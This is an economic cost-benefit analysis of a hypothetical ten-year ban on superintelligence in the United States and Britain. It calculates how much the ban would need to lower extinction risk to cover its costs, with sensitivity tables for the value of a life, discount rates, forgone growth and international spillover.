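How much would a ten-year US ban on superintelligence have to lower the risk of extinction to cover its costs? The inputs below are all assumptions, not forecasts, and are round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| US economy | $30 trillion a year, with no ordinary growth |
| Measurable costs | 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years |
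| Growth forgone | A 10% chance of losing $10 trillion a year of extra output in years 6 to 10 |
| Population | 340 million |
| Value of a statistical life | $13 million |
| Catastrophe | Everyone dies in year 10 |
| Discount rate | 3% |

An extra $10 trillion would make the economy a third larger. The main case assumes the country gets this gain in full as soon as the ban ends, so the ban delays it by five years. This assumption fits a one-off rise in output. If superintelligence instead made the economy grow faster every year, the country would stay five years behind and the loss would keep increasing.

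### The main case

At a 3% discount rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today, and $1 a year in years 6 to 10 is worth $3.95.

Measurable costs = $0.15 trillion × 8.53 = $1.28 trillion

Growth forgone = 10% × $10 trillion × 3.95 = $3.95 trillion

Total cost = $5.23 trillion

Loss if everyone dies = 340 million × $13 million / 1.03^10 = $3,289 trillion

Break-even fall in risk = $5.23 trillion / $3,289 trillion = 0.16 percentage points

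The ban therefore covers its costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 630. If it lowered the risk by half a percentage point, the benefit would be $16.4 trillion, about three times the cost. If it lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, the benefit would be $3.3 trillion and the country would be $1.9 trillion worse off.

At 7%, the other rate American agencies must use, the total cost falls to $4.0 trillion but the break-even figure rises to 0.18 points. At 2%, the default in the rescinded 2023 Circular, it is 0.15 points. The rate has little effect on the break-even figure because most of the costs come only a few years before the catastrophe, so discounting shrinks both by similar proportions.

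The assumed value of a life is close to the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million for 2023. The department's current figure of $14.2 million would lower the break-even point to 0.15. Jones would instead reduce the value by a quarter, because an average American with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left in ten years. This would raise the break-even point to 0.21. The adjustment makes sense if only people alive today count, but it is unnecessary if children born during the ban count too, because the average age in year 10 will then be about the same as now.

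### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the main case | Total cost | Break-even fall in risk | Compared with the main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a tenth of the risk reduction survives, because others build the system | $5.2 trillion | 1.59 points | 10 times |
| The ban postpones the catastrophe by five years but does not prevent it | $5.2 trillion | 1.16 points | 7.3 times |
| The extra output never arrives, even after the ban | $30.0 trillion | 0.91 points | 5.7 times |
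| A life is worth $2.5 million | $5.2 trillion | 0.83 points | 5.2 times |
| The chance of the gain is 50% | $21.0 trillion | 0.64 points | 4.0 times |
| The gain is $30 trillion a year | $13.1 trillion | 0.40 points | 2.5 times |
| Measurable costs are 1% of GDP | $6.5 trillion | 0.20 points | 1.2 times |
| The discount rate is 7% | $4.0 trillion | 0.18 points | 1.1 times |
| Main case | $5.2 trillion | 0.16 points | 1 |
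| μ is 2 | $4.2 trillion | 0.13 points | 0.8 times |
| A review after five years has a 50% chance of ending the ban | $3.0 trillion | 0.09 points | 0.6 times |
| The chance of the gain is 1% | $1.7 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.3 times |

The top row gives the reduction that the ban would achieve if every country stopped. This figure is probably too high, because the United States could still import some of the gains. If development has a 90% chance of moving abroad, and Americans can then import 60% of the gains, the break-even figure falls from 1.59 to 0.94.

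In the second row, the ban has to postpone 1.16 points of risk. At a 3% discount rate, delaying a catastrophe by five years is worth only 14% as much as preventing it.

The discount rate matters more if the extra output never arrives, because the losses then continue forever. The break-even figure is then 0.50 points at 7%, 0.91 at 3% and 1.29 at 2%. A low rate therefore makes the ban much harder to justify, although it makes the ban slightly easier to justify in the main case.

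A life value of $2.5 million is about 28 years of output per person. That is closer to what someone could pay out of a lifetime's income, but it is less than a fifth of the value American agencies use for other risks, so an agency would have to explain why it used a lower value here.

The review row assumes that officials end the ban early only if they have learned that superintelligence would be safe, and that ending it adds no risk. Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis over standard discounting for problems involving irreversibility. In this example, a review clause lowers the break-even figure by more than 40%, so supporters of a ban could strengthen their case by including such a clause in the law.

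The order of the rows depends partly on how far each input moves. The top row divides the risk reduction by ten, whereas the row for measurable costs only doubles them. A fairer ranking makes each input worse for the ban by a factor of two:

1. Halving the value of a life, or the share of the risk reduction that survives, raises the break-even figure to 0.32 points.
2. Doubling the chance or the size of the forgone gain raises it to 0.28.
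3. Doubling the measurable costs raises it to 0.20.
4. Doubling the discount rate raises it to 0.17.

Apart from the value of a life, the inputs that economists can measure or look up in guidance therefore affect the result least.

Changing one input at a time also does not show how the changes combine. The break-even figure is more than 47 percentage points if the extra output never arrives, a life is valued at $2.5 million and only a tenth of the risk reduction remains. An opponent of the ban could defend each of these assumptions separately, and a supporter could reply with an equally selective set that favors the ban.

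### How large a gain would reverse the result

Suppose now that the ban lowers the risk by half a percentage point. It then fails wherever the break-even figure is above 0.5.

| Extra output each year | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 0.04 points | 0.07 points | 0.22 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.16 points | 0.64 points |
| $30 trillion | 0.07 points | 0.40 points | 1.84 points |
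| $100 trillion | 0.16 points | 1.24 points | 6.04 points |

If the gain is $10 trillion a year, the ban fails the cost-benefit test once the chance of the gain reaches 38%. If the chance stays at 10%, the ban fails once the gain reaches about $38 trillion a year, which would more than double the economy. If the ban reduces the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, a 6% chance of the $10 trillion gain is enough to make it fail.

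These figures treat every extra dollar as equally valuable (a μ of 0). The next table applies higher values of μ, with the chance of the gain held at 10%.

| μ | Break-even fall in risk, gain of $10 trillion a year | Break-even fall in risk, gain of $100 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 points | 1.24 points |
| 1 | 0.14 points | 0.57 points |
| 1.25 | 0.14 points | 0.48 points |
| 2 | 0.13 points | 0.32 points |

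The value of μ hardly matters for the smaller gain, because people who are a third richer still value extra money nearly as much as before. It can decide the result for the larger gain, where a ban that lowers the risk by half a point fails if μ is 1 and narrowly passes if μ is 1.25. Freeman and Groom consider both values plausible for Britain.

Better medicine could raise the break-even figure again. Roughly 3 million Americans die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented half of those deaths in each of years 6 to 10, the lives saved would be worth $19.5 trillion a year at $13 million each. That is nearly twice the extra output in the main case. Including these lives, with the same 10% chance, raises the main break-even figure from 0.16 to 0.39. This probably overstates the effect, since most of the people saved would be old and have fewer years left than the average American.

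### Spending on safety instead

A ban should also be compared with other ways of lowering the risk. In Jones's central case, spending a full year's GDP on safety lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. With the inputs used here, a government that spread this spending over ten years would incur a cost of about $26 trillion for a benefit worth only $8.2 trillion.

This seems inconsistent with Jones's finding that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The conflict appears to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of his paper. Jones measures income in units of ten years' GDP when he calculates how much safety the money buys, but he values a life at 180 units of one year's consumption. In ten-year units a life would be worth 18, and the best amount to spend in his central case would be zero unless the initial risk was above about 2.4%.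 The same mismatch would affect his other estimates of optimal spending, including the simulations.

A few billion dollars spent on the most promising safety research might achieve far more per dollar than Jones's model assumes, so that does not make a ban better than such research. But an appraiser should not use his percentages as evidence that a costly policy would pass a cost-benefit test.

### The same calculation for Britain

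A British version uses a GDP of £3 trillion, a population of 69 million and the new official discount rate of 3%. As before, the value per life is £2.8 million, measurable costs are 0.5% of GDP, and there is a 10% chance of forgoing extra output worth a third of GDP in years 6 to 10.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable costs | $1.28 trillion | £0.13 trillion |
| Growth forgone | $3.95 trillion | £0.40 trillion |
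| Value of lowering the risk by one point | $32.9 trillion | £1.44 trillion |
| Break-even fall in risk | 0.16 points | 0.36 points |

The British break-even figure is more than twice the American one because Britain's official value of a life equals about 64 years of output per person, compared with 147 in the United States. The British value is in 2020–21 prices, so updating it for inflation would lower the break-even figure somewhat.

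The change in the official discount rate makes almost no difference, since the break-even figure at the old 3.5% was 0.37. Other parts of Freeman and Groom's advice matter more. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, which they accept as a possible default, the figure falls to 0.30. They also recommend income weights that count money 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. These weights lower the figure to about 0.20 if all the forgone output would have gone to people with twice the average income. Discounting everything at their social insurance rate of 1.5% gives 0.35.

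A ban by Britain alone would be harder to justify. If developers in other countries carried on and only a tenth of the risk reduction remained, the break-even figure would be 3.6 points. British officials would therefore have good reason to appraise a ban as part of an international agreement, and to estimate separately what Britain's participation adds.

### The missing input

None of these calculations can show how much a ban would actually lower the risk. A reader has to supply that number, and it depends on several others that nobody can measure. For example, suppose that:

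- developers have a 30% chance of building superintelligence within ten years if there is no ban
- it has a 5% chance of killing everyone if they do
- a ban has a 50% chance of holding
- if it holds, researchers use the time to remove a fifth of the danger.

Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.15 points, so the American ban narrowly fails. If the chance of the ban holding is 60% instead of 50%, the reduction is 0.18 points and the ban narrowly passes, but no evidence available to an official could distinguish a 50% chance from a 60% chance.

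The chance that superintelligence kills everyone has a much larger effect. At 1% the reduction is 0.03 points, well below the break-even figure, and at 10% it is 0.30 points, well above it.

The chance that developers succeed has a limited effect on the result because it changes both the ban's benefits and its costs. Doubling it to 60% doubles the reduction in risk to 0.30 points, but it should also double the chance of the economic gain, from 10% to 20%, which raises the break-even figure to 0.28. The ban then passes by a small margin, mainly because the measurable costs have stayed the same. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon could therefore reach similar conclusions about the ban. Disagreement about how dangerous it would be, or whether ten years of research would make it safer, could lead to opposite conclusions even among people who agree on the date.
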